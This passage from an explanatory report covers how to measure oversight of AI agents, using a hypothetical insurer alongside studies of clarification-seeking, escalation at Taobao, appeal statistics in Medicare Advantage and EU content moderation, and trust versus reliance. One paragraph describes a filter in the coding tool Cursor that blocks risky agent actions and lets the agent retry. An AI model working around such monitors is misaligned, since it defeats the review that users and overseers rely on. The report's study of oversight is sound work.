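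Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to predict at each step whether it would complete its task. On simulated household tasks, the average gap between its confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model got better at recognizing tasks it would fail, but still had trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such predictions would help an insurer decide which claims to send to a person at the start, but not when to stop an agent that had gone wrong partway through.

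Simple clues can account for part of the apparent skill in such tests. In Hathidara's tests on recorded tasks, a predictor that used only the step number and output length did better than the trained confidence estimate in two of three environments. Some of the signal remained after these clues were removed.

Agents that ask questions can likewise ask too few or too many. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and let agents ask a simulated person for them. Precision was the share of an agent's questions that concerned a real gap, and recall was the share of gaps it resolved by asking.

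| Model and task | Precision | Recall | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 54% | 61% | 91% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 54% | 23% | 86% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 26% | 35% | 69% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 52% | 27% | 67% | 1% |

Success means solving a task in at least one of three attempts. The drops are large partly because the researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. The simulated person also treated any question outside the prepared list as irrelevant, which may have lowered precision. Newer models have replaced those in the table, but *iPrefBench* (2026), an October test of agents that operate phones, found a similar pattern. The best agent asked for 44.3% of the information that only the user could provide.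 Prompting agents to ask more raised recall and task success but lowered precision.

Results also depend on what counts as one case. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) measures whether an agent asked for clarification at any point in an unclear task. An agent that asked about one of five gaps would succeed by that measure, but its recall would be 20% by the measure Trinh and colleagues use.

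### Late handovers at Alibaba

Even a correctly escalated case can go badly if it reaches a person too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines a randomized experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Of 647 customer service workers, 302 supervised an AI agent that handled some standard requests, while the others answered every chat themselves. Software escalated a chat if the request went beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also take over on their own initiative.

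The researchers compared 11,069 chats that the agent started with similar chats handled entirely by people:

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Customers who returned within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 41% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
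| Worker took over | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer (not significant at 5%) | 0.52 lower |
| No escalation | 35.0% | 65% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

Escalations for frustration tended to come late in the chat. Workers then replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution than after other escalations. Wang and colleagues think workers saw these conversations as beyond repair. Pay may have contributed, because workers earned a volume-based rate on these chats and a quality bonus on others. But pay can't explain the whole difference, since chats escalated for technical problems also had the volume-based rate.

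Random assignment supports the comparison between the two groups of workers, but not the comparison between rows of the table. The researchers matched chats on features such as the type of problem and the tone of the customer's first message, but they couldn't match on frustration that developed later. As a result, they compared customers who had become upset with many who had stayed calm, which probably makes late escalation look more harmful than it was.

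The last row also shows that the number of missed escalations can depend on how need is defined. Customers whose chats were never escalated returned no more often than others, which suggests that the agent solved their problems about as well as a person would, but they gave much lower ratings. The software may have missed few chats that needed a person if need means only that the problem would otherwise remain unsolved, but many if customer satisfaction counts too.

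Late escalation matters less if nothing has gone wrong in the meantime. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) tested handovers from a cheap AI model to an expensive one. On a coding task, switching early scored 96 and kept 13% of the possible savings, while switching late scored 94 and kept 82%. On a task that involved writing text from data, a late switch lowered the score from 49.3 to 45.6. Quality tended to suffer when the cheap model had already produced part of the final work.

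### Whether the recipient can act

A person who receives an escalated case needs enough information to decide it. Jarmak suggests that each escalation state what is at stake, ask a question that the recipient can answer in one line, list the options with a recommendation, and explain why the system can't decide. Tallam warns that people who get too many requests without context approve them automatically. But a recommendation can sway the person in close cases, as Albright found with bail judges, so the insurer may do better to show the evidence before the recommendation.

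The recipient also needs the power to change the result. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that effective intervention requires both understanding and control, and that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. A claims reviewer is in that position if they recognize a wrong denial but can't authorize the payment, or if they reject a payment the agent has already made. Jarmak therefore recommends specifying which actions stop while a case waits and who can restart them.

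The insurer could track handovers with three measures:

- Waiting time = time when a person opened the case − time of escalation
- Repeat request rate = escalated cases in which the claimant had to supply the same information again ÷ all escalated cases
- First recipient decision rate = cases decided by the first person to receive them ÷ all escalated cases

The insurer should report the slowest 5% of waiting times as well as the median, because a few urgent claims may wait for days while most move quickly. A high first recipient decision rate is a good sign only if the decisions are right, since someone who approves everything would score 100%.

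### Companies' own figures

Most published escalation rates come from companies that sell the systems. According to *Salesforce Crosses 1 Million Agentforce Conversations*, a Salesforce executive said in mid-2025 that the rate at which the AI agent on the company's help site handed over to people had fallen from 26% at launch to 5%. ITWeb reported company figures from July 2025 in which the agent resolved 85% of queries and escalated 5%, leaving about 10% neither resolved nor escalated. Salesforce now reports that the agent resolved more than 63% of more than five million conversations, but gives no escalation rate with that figure.

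The fall from 26% to 5% could mean that the agent improved, that customers brought easier questions, or that it became harder to reach a person. We can't tell which from the later resolution rate, because the company may have changed its definition or its mix of customers. None of these figures measures how many of the remaining customers needed a person.

Coding tools have the same problem with denominators. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a filter that checks risky actions by agents in the coding tool Cursor. By the company's figures, the filter blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the 4% covers only actions that reached the filter. A block also doesn't always reach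 the user, because the filter first sends the agent an explanation and the agent can try something safer. The company doesn't report how many dangerous actions the filter lets through.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall both above 90% for a customer service agent's handovers to a person. Those figures come from the developers' own testing, where testers can decide in advance which scripted customers need a person. With real customers, a company has to find that out afterwards.

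### Holding escalation within a target band

Tallam proposes comparing the escalation rate with a target band instead of trying to minimize it. Too few escalations may mean important actions go unreviewed, and too many exhaust the reviewers. A band also discourages managers from presenting every fall in escalations as progress.

The right escalation rate changes with the cases, as Tallam partly acknowledges by saying that it depends on policy and threats. Suppose the insurer sets a band of 8% to 12%, and a storm doubles the number of difficult claims from 10,000 to 20,000 while the total stays at 100,000. If 20% of the agent's recommendations on difficult claims are wrong, escalating each one brings a net gain of $30. The band allows at most 12,000 escalations, so at least 8,000 difficult claims would not reach reviewers, and the insurer would forgo $240,000 or more. But if the storm also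 created the three-day backlog described earlier, the gain would disappear, because 20% would then be the break-even error rate.

The lower limit can cause waste too. If a better agent left only 4,000 claims worth escalating, the insurer would have to send reviewers another 4,000 to reach 8%. With a 3% chance of error on each claim, every extra review would lose about $24. Staff could also meet the target by escalating easy claims, which wouldn't catch many more errors.

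A band therefore works better as an alarm than as a target. The insurer could set one for each type of claim, so that a change in the mix of claims would not set off the alarm. If the rate left the band, staff would check whether the claims, the agent or the reviewers' workload had changed before adjusting the threshold.

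## Appeals and contestability

Escalation rules determine which claims a person reviews before the insurer decides them. After a denial, the claimant has to ask for a person to review the claim. The insurer's agent denies 10,000 claims a month on its own, 1,000 of them wrongly. Unless an audit happens to pick a wrongly denied claim, an appeal is the claimant's main protection against the agent's mistake.

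Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. A right to appeal is not enough, because the person must also receive notice of the decision, such as a denial letter, and any remedy they win, such as a payment.

### From notice to repair

A challenge can fail at any of eight steps, and each has its own rate:

| Step | Rate | How it can fail at the insurer |
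|---|---|---|
| Notice | People told of the decision ÷ people it affected | The letter goes to an old address |
| Usable reason | Notices with a reason the person could dispute ÷ notices received | The letter only cites a clause number |
| Access to appeal | People with an appeal route they can use ÷ people notified | The only route is an online form in English |
| Filing | Decisions appealed ÷ decisions open to appeal | The claimant assumes the insurer is right |
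| Independent review | Appeals decided by someone with no part in the first decision ÷ appeals decided | The agent checks its own denial |
| Time to decision | Appeals decided by the deadline ÷ appeals due by then | Difficult appeals stay at the bottom of the pile |
| Reversal | Decisions changed ÷ appeals decided | The reviewer trusts the agent |
| Repair | Reversals that made good the loss ÷ all reversals | The insurer pays the claim but not the cost of the delay |

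Organizations can usually calculate the filing and reversal rates from their records, but other rates take more work. To measure usable reasons, the insurer could show a sample of claimants their own letters and ask what evidence might change the decision. This fits the argument in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A homeowner whose letter mentions a slow leak can work out that a plumber's statement would help, but probably couldn't if the letter mentioned only "clause 14(b)".

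Measuring the steps before an appeal shows where people drop out. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 people. Of these, 950 receive the denial letter, 600 of those can tell what to dispute, 500 of those have an appeal route they can use, and 300 appeal. The largest group lost is the 350 people who received a letter but couldn't tell what to dispute, so the insurer should start by rewriting its letters.

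The average time to decision can hide a backlog because it leaves out open appeals. If reviewers decide 500 easy appeals in 10 days each and leave 100 hard ones open, the average is 10 days. A measure that covers every appeal due for a decision would include those 100.

Repairing the harm from a wrong decision is also easy to overlook, because the case closes when the decision is reversed. If a fifth of the people who win their appeals have borrowed money at an average cost of $300, as in the earlier example of harm, paying their claims late does not cover the cost of the loans.

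### What current law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. If the insurer's customers lived in the EU, the article could apply to denials the agent made alone, but not to denials a reviewer had properly considered.

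The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticized the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states later dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Article 22 has not changed, because the final text still has to be negotiated.

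The Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms two ways to challenge a decision, such as the removal of a post. Under Article 20, platforms must offer a free internal complaint process and can't decide complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. In an interview with Tech Policy Press (2025), the researcher Paddy Leerssen described these bodies' decisions as advisory, because platforms don't have to follow them.

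The EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation, but no right to appeal. *Article 86* (European Commission) applies when an organization relies on the output of certain high-risk AI systems for a decision that significantly affects someone. That person can ask the organization to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers both automated decisions and those people make with an AI system's help. Article 85 lets anyone report a suspected breach of the Act to a supervisory authority, but such a report is not an appeal against a decision.

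A comparison by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that the amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 left the wording of both articles unchanged. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying the systems that Article 86 covers do not apply until 2 December 2027. Article 86 itself was not postponed, so the right to an explanation seems to apply already, but it is unclear how anyone can rely on it before the classification rules apply.

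In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, issued memo M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate", and they can waive the requirement in some circumstances. Agencies had a year to bring each system into compliance or stop using it. The memo doesn't apply to private companies such as insurers.

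The CIO Council's *AI in Action* gives a rough access rate for the federal government. Nearly half of the AI uses that agencies classed as affecting people's rights in December 2024, under earlier rules, had a process for appealing or opting out. Agencies have since listed 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs (Government Executive, 2026). But FedScoop found that some agencies removed the high-impact label from systems around the April 2026 deadline. Relabeling can raise the access rate even if nobody gains a right to appeal. If 200 of 400 high-impact systems had an appeal process and agencies removed the label from 50 that didn't, the rate would rise from 50% to 57%.

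### The insurer's 600 appeals

Claimants appeal 600 of the agent's 10,000 denials, and the insurer's staff reverse half of them:

| | Wrong denials | Right denials | All denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by the agent | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Appealed | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Reversed | 270 | 30 | 300 |

Several rates follow:

- Appeal rate = 600 ÷ 10,000 = 6%
- Reversal rate = 300 ÷ 600 = 50%
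- Share of denials reversed = 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3%
- Share of denials that were wrong = 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10%
- Share of wrong denials put right = 270 ÷ 1,000 = 27%

The insurer can read the first three from its records, but none of them is a good estimate of the agent's error rate. A journalist who applied the 50% reversal rate to all denials would conclude that 5,000 were wrong, five times the true number. A manager who counted only the reversals would report 300. Both errors come from appeal selection, a form of verification bias, because people appealed 30% of the wrong denials but only 3.3% of the correct ones.

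Even if every appeal had been decided correctly, the records would not show how many of the 9,400 unappealed denials were wrong, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 3% to 97%.

The insurer's audit already gives the share of denials that were wrong. To estimate the share of those it corrected, the insurer can check what happened to the 50 wrong denials in the audit. It can expect to find that claimants appealed about 15 and that staff reversed 13 or 14, which would give an estimate of 27%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. For this, the insurer has to audit claims whose appeals are over, because paying people sooner would remove their reason to appeal. It should still pay everyone the audit finds it wrongly denied.

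### US Medicare Advantage

US health insurers report appeals on a much larger scale. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the government's own Medicare coverage, which mainly serves people aged 65 and over. Nearly all their members need prior authorization, meaning the insurer's approval before treatment, for some services. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by a health policy research group, covers requests and appeals:

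1. Insurers decided 52.8 million requests and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part.
2. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, or about 470,000.
3. Insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 380,000.
4. Insurers therefore overturned 11.5% × 80.7% = 9.3% of all denials.

Insurers overturned 80.7% of appealed denials, which is 9.3% of all denials. This doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong, because nobody appealed 88.5% of them. Even if every appeal ended correctly, that share could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%.

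The lower limit is uncertain too, because a reversal does not always mean the first decision was wrong. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied on appeal. In that case, the denial may have been reasonable on the evidence available, even though the patient needed the treatment. The same is true of the homeowner who sent a plumber's statement with the appeal.

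When an appeal overturns a denial, the insurer can record whether the reviewer relied on new evidence. A reversal based on the original file suggests that the first decision was wrong. If the reviewer relied on a new document, the insurer should ask whether it could have requested the document before denying the claim. If the same document is missing from hundreds of requests, the application form may be the cause.

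Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the data also include requests that staff decided without it and don't separate the two. A bill in Congress would require plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI.

Appeal and overturn rates vary widely between insurers. Members or their doctors appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser overturned 51.0% of appealed denials, and Centene overturned 95.5%. Kaiser therefore reversed about 0.8% of all its denials, compared with an average of 9.3%. Kaiser may have wrongly denied fewer requests, or its members may have found it harder to appeal. It also generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may make different requests.

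Figures for the government's own Medicare coverage show even more clearly why the reversal rate needs an appeal rate beside it. In fiscal year 2022, it required prior authorization for only a few kinds of service:

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | All denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
| Some hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
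| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |

Medical equipment had by far the highest reversal rate, but the smallest share of denials overturned.

Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, but insurers still overturned more than 80% of appealed denials every year. If patients and doctors had already been appealing nearly all the denials that insurers would reverse, the extra appeals should have lowered that rate. The rate stayed high, which suggests that many of the denials nobody appealed would also have been overturned on appeal. The evidence is indirect, because the insurers' members and the treatments they requested also changed.

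### Why a later analysis gives 67%

In August 2026, KFF published a lower overturn rate for Medicare Advantage, 67%, in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The two figures measure different things:

| | January analysis | August analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the data | 2024 | 2025 |
| Requests | Standard and urgent | Standard only |
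| Insurers | All that reported to the government | The six largest, with data covering 69% of members |
| Calculation | Overturned appeals ÷ all decided appeals | Insurers' percentages, weighted by number of members |
| Result | 80.7% | 67% |

The weighting can make a large difference to the average overturn rate. Suppose two insurers have 10 million members each. One decides 1,000 appeals and overturns 40%, and the other decides 9,000 and overturns 90%. Weighting by members gives an average of 65%. Weighting by appeals gives 85%, because 8,500 of the 10,000 appeals led to a reversal.

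Something similar probably happened here. Kaiser overturned 40% of appealed standard denials in 2025, and its low appeal rate in 2024 suggests it had few appeals. Weighting by members gives its low overturn rate more influence than weighting by appeals would. KFF could not weight by appeals because insurers only had to publish percentages. The drop from 80.7% to 67% is therefore not good evidence that insurers became stricter.

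An insurer that reports a 0% reversal rate without counts may have rejected every appeal or received none. KFF left out one Medicaid insurer's appeals figure because the insurer had used a different denominator. A rule proposed in 2026 would require insurers to publish the counts and use standard denominators.

### Content moderation in the European Union

Online platforms receive far more appeals than insurers do. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal processes, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. These roughly 50 million reversals restored many posts and accounts, but they also suggest that platforms made many mistakes. The Commission doesn't give the total number of decisions alongside these figures, so they can't be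 used to calculate an appeal rate. The figures also combine decisions made by software and by people.

Few disputes go to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. Because the platforms' own reviewers receive different cases, comparing overturn rates doesn't show which group is more generous.

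One of these bodies, set up with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, describes its work in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*. From April 2025 to March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were eligible, meaning that they fell within its scope and contained enough information. It made these decisions:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
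| Overturned the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Decided for the user because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

Of the three possible reversal rates, the most informative is 59%, which covers only cases where the reviewers saw the content. Counting default decisions as reversals raises the rate to 88%, but those decisions show only that the platform failed to supply the content. Dividing the 1,714 reviewed reversals by all decisions gives 17%, which treats the platform as right in every default case. An earlier figure of "over three-quarters", which Tech Policy Press reported in October 2025, also included cases where the platform had sent nothing.

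Even the 59% doesn't represent all the disputes. Suspended accounts made up 44% of eligible disputes, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 of the suspension cases the center had decided. Most of the reviewed cases concerned posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them.

| Dispute | Share of eligible disputes | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | 44% | 35% |
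| Removed content | 16% | 52% |
| Content left up | 39% | 63% |

Weighting the three reversal rates by their share of eligible disputes, as the insurer weights its audit, gives about 49% instead of 59%. This estimate is rough because the platforms affected which cases the center could review. They may have sent content more often when it was easy to find or when they expected to win.

A decision in the user's favor may also change nothing, because the center's decisions aren't binding. Platforms don't consistently report whether they carried them out. After three civil society groups submitted reports of hate speech, the center sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions, but it knows of only a handful that they implemented. The center took 65 days on average, which is especially slow for someone whose income depends on a suspended account, or for a football player receiving racist abuse after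 a match.

### Who does not appeal

People who don't appeal may have accepted the decision, but they may also have missed the letter, lacked time, thought they would lose or decided that a small claim wasn't worth the effort. KFF says appealing can be complicated and time-consuming for patients and doctors, and cites earlier research in which a quarter of insured adults had trouble understanding specific terms their insurer used.

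Appeals Centre Europe received eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in roughly seven months. Pinterest has fewer users than the other platforms, but the center also suggested ways to tell users more clearly that they can appeal. A company that treated a low number of disputes as a sign of satisfied users would have a reason to keep its appeal process hard to find.

Help from an organization can make appeals much more common. The center accepts disputes about content in most EU languages, but people have to fill in its form in one of seven languages, and Slovak isn't one of them. Slovakia was still among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person, possibly because the Slovak association digiQ submitted hate speech cases. Reviewers overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the digiQ cases where they saw the content. That figure doesn't describe Slovak posts in general,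 because digiQ may have been good at choosing posts that broke the rules.

If one group appeals less often than others, appeals can hide the errors it suffers. In the earlier example, the insurer's translation tool was involved in 150 of the 1,000 wrong denials. Suppose only 15 of those claimants appeal, compared with 285 of the 850 who filed in English:

| | Wrong denials | Appealed | Share appealed |
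|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in English | 850 | 285 | 34% |
| Filed through translation | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

Translated claims account for 15% of the wrong denials but only 5% of the appeals against them. If the insurer used appeals to decide which errors to fix first, it would give the translation tool too little attention. It could learn more by calling a random sample of people who didn't appeal and asking whether they understood the letter, knew they could appeal and still disagreed with the decision. An interpreter would have to make some of those calls.

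### Bad decisions or good review

The reversal rate depends on which denials people appeal and on how reviewers treat them, so it follows the same formula as the override rate. Here s is the share of appeals that concern wrong denials, and d and f are the shares of appealed wrong and right denials that reviewers reverse:

- Reversal rate = s × d + (1 − s) × f
- 50% × 90% + 50% × 10% = 50%

A fall in the rate can therefore be good or bad news. Each of these changes would lower the insurer's rate if everything else stayed the same:

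| Change | Reversal rate | Wrong denials put right | Upheld denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 27% | 10% |
| The agent makes half as many wrong denials | 37% | 27% | 5% |
| Twice as many wrongly denied people appeal, and three times as many rightly denied people | 42% | 54% | 7% |
| Reviewers reverse only 30% of wrong denials and no right ones | 15% | 9% | 41% |

The second and third rows are improvements for claimants who were wrongly denied. In the last row, reviewers have mostly stopped correcting the agent, but a manager who treated reversals as a sign of bad decisions would rate this row the best.

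Medicare Advantage may have such a high reversal rate partly because a case automatically goes to an independent reviewer if the plan upholds its own denial. According to KFF, the inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this encourages plans to review the first appeal carefully. In the same analysis, Medicaid managed care plans and marketplace insurers, which have no such automatic medical review, overturned 47% and 43% of appealed denials. The comparison fits the inspector general's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the three markets cover different people and treatments.

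Some bills in Congress would penalize insurers whose denials are overturned on appeal too often. Insurers could avoid the penalty by denying fewer valid requests, but also by rejecting more appeals or making appeals harder to file. A penalty would be safer if an outside reviewer checked the denials that insurers upheld.

The insurer can make the same check by having experts do a blind second review of 100 randomly chosen denials that were upheld on appeal. Given the insurer's present reviewers, the experts should find about 10 wrong denials. If they found about 40, the appeal process would have a serious problem, however low the reversal rate was.

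## User trust and reliance

A claimant who trusts the insurer may not appeal a wrong denial, and a reviewer who trusts the agent may not override a wrong recommendation. Trust is people's belief that a system will help them when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what they do with its output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system itself and doesn't depend on what people think of it. One measure of it is how often the system is right, which for the insurer's agent is 80% of escalated claims.

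Reviewers and claimants need separate surveys because they know different things. With 20 reviewers, each sees about 500 recommendations a month and can learn where the agent tends to fail. A claimant usually sees one decision and may be judging the insurer more than the agent. Claimants also can't choose whether the agent handles their claim, so the closest they come to relying on it is accepting the decision instead of challenging it.

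### What trust surveys measure

The most widely used questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000), has 12 items and was meant to produce a single trust score. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) tested it on 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted two separate measures, trust and distrust. A reviewer with no strong views can therefore get the same average score as one who finds the agent very useful but also worrying.

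The standard trust scale has other faults, according to *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026). It tends to produce overly positive answers, and some of its general statements make little sense for a particular use. A patient with a rash, for example, can't easily say whether an AI system "behaves in an underhanded manner". Many scales also ask how trustworthy a system seems, although someone may doubt a system and still follow its advice. Kopka and colleagues wrote a 10-item scale for AI health advice and tested it on 385 people. Its scores were more closely associated with following the advice than scores on general trust scales were.

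*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item version of the standard scale, which a busy claims department might prefer. Scores on this version predicted whether people intended to rely on a system, but they can't show whether that reliance would be justified.

Some companies use a satisfaction score instead. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) measured developers' trust in a coding tool with a Net Promoter Score, which usually comes from asking how likely people are to recommend a product on a scale from 0 to 10:

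- Net Promoter Score = percentage answering 9 or 10 − percentage answering 0 to 6
- 44 − 9.6 = 34.4

Willingness to recommend a tool is a poor measure of trust, because a developer might recommend it for saving typing and still check every line it writes. None of the 125 developers gave a score below 4. Perhaps nobody strongly disliked the tool, or those who did had stopped using it and ignored the survey.

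An organization can check how much missing survey answers could change its results. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, student radiographers' average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 during the study, but 54 students answered at the start and only 44 at the end. The final average would have been 2.8 if the ten missing students had all answered 0, and 3.7 if they had all answered 5, so average trust fell by between 0.4 and 1.3 points. If only a fifth of the insurer's claimants answered a survey on the same scale, the range of possible averages would be four points wide, which is too wide to be useful.

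An average can also hide differences between types of case. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* surveyed 57 clinicians, of whom 75% trusted AI for stable patients on a ward but only 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. An insurer would learn more by asking reviewers separately how much they trust the agent on storm damage and on stolen jewelry than by asking about the agent in general.

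### Calculating reliance from logs

The insurer can calculate its reviewers' reliance from the earlier table of 10,000 escalated claims:

- Acceptance of right outputs = right recommendations accepted ÷ all right recommendations = 7,700 ÷ 8,000 = 96.25%
- Rejection of right outputs = right recommendations overridden ÷ all right recommendations = 300 ÷ 8,000 = 3.75%
- Acceptance of wrong outputs = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations = 800 ÷ 2,000 = 40%
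- Reliance slope = acceptance of right outputs − acceptance of wrong outputs = 96.25% − 40% = 56.25 points

The slope measures how well reviewers tell right recommendations from wrong ones. It is 100 points if they accept every right recommendation and reject every wrong one, and zero if they accept both equally often. The insurer needs the correct answers as well as the log to calculate it, as it does for missed errors.

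A high average level of trust says nothing about the slope, because the average describes attitudes to the agent as a whole and the slope depends on the difference between cases. Even the average acceptance rate, which measures behavior directly, leaves the slope open:

| Reviewers | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | All outputs accepted | Slope (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's reviewers | 96.25% | 40% | 85% | 56.25 |
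| Accept 85% at random | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Override only right outputs | 81.25% | 100% | 85% | −18.75 |
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

People who accept every recommendation probably trust the agent a great deal, and people who reject every one probably don't trust it at all, but both have a slope of zero. Raising trust can make decisions worse. Suppose a training course persuades the insurer's reviewers to accept 99% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones. The slope falls to 39 points, and wrong decisions on escalated claims rise from 1,100 to 1,280 a month.

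The slope can mislead if the insurer reports it without the two acceptance rates. Reviewers who accepted 60% of right recommendations and 3.75% of wrong ones would also have a slope of 56.25 points, but they would reject 3,200 right recommendations a month.

The slope also can't show whether the agent changed anyone's mind. A reviewer who accepts a right recommendation may have been about to make the same decision anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance and found that 20 of them had people decide before seeing the AI's advice. This allows two further measures:

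- Relative AI reliance = people who switched from a wrong decision to right advice ÷ people who first decided wrongly and got right advice
- Relative self-reliance = people who kept a right decision despite wrong advice ÷ people who first decided rightly and got wrong advice

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* studied dermatologists who received AI advice. They were good at resisting wrong advice (self-reliance was 85.6%), but they ignored so much right advice (AI reliance was only 10%) that the AI barely improved their accuracy.

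### Studies that measured trust and reliance together

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to each judge AI advice on 21 invented patients. The advice was right for 10 patients and deliberately wrong for 11. The clinicians accepted or rejected each piece of advice, rated their trust in it from 1 to 7, and then learned whether it was right.

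Clinicians trusted wrong advice about 0.8 points less than right advice, but still accepted 50% of the wrong advice. They rejected 16.5% of the right advice, so the difference in rejection rates (the slope) was about 34 percentage points. Many clinicians seem to have had doubts that weren't strong enough to make them reject the advice. One of the three trust questions asked how likely they were to act on the advice, so the trust score partly measured intended reliance, which makes the gap between their scores and their decisions more striking.

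Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing decisions as rejections. The slope could be from 27 to 41 points, depending on what those clinicians would have decided. The study doesn't show how often clinicians accept wrong advice at work, where they can examine the patient and the advice is presumably right more than half the time.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tracked doctors' trust in a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. Twenty doctors diagnosed 30 cases each, first alone and then with the AI's advice. After each case they saw the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. In these cases they also rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

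Trust therefore affected reliance, but people with higher trust accepted more of both right and wrong advice. Across this task and two versions of a science quiz, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations are based on averages for each level of trust. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual decisions, so a trust score would predict a single decision much less well.

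People can also rely on a system they distrust. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's answers but used it heavily, partly because asking a human expert might make them look incompetent. Similarly, Anthropic found experienced users who approved their coding agent's actions automatically. These users may have trusted the agent, or just wanted to save time.

Field evidence is much scarcer. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 45 suitable studies of clinicians. Only two took place in real clinics, and only five measured attitudes, decisions and performance together. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes a workplace study in which developers came to find AI tools more useful and enjoyable with regular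 use. Their views of the tools' trustworthiness didn't change. They said they were more productive, but logged output such as lines of code didn't change either.

### How monitoring changes reliance

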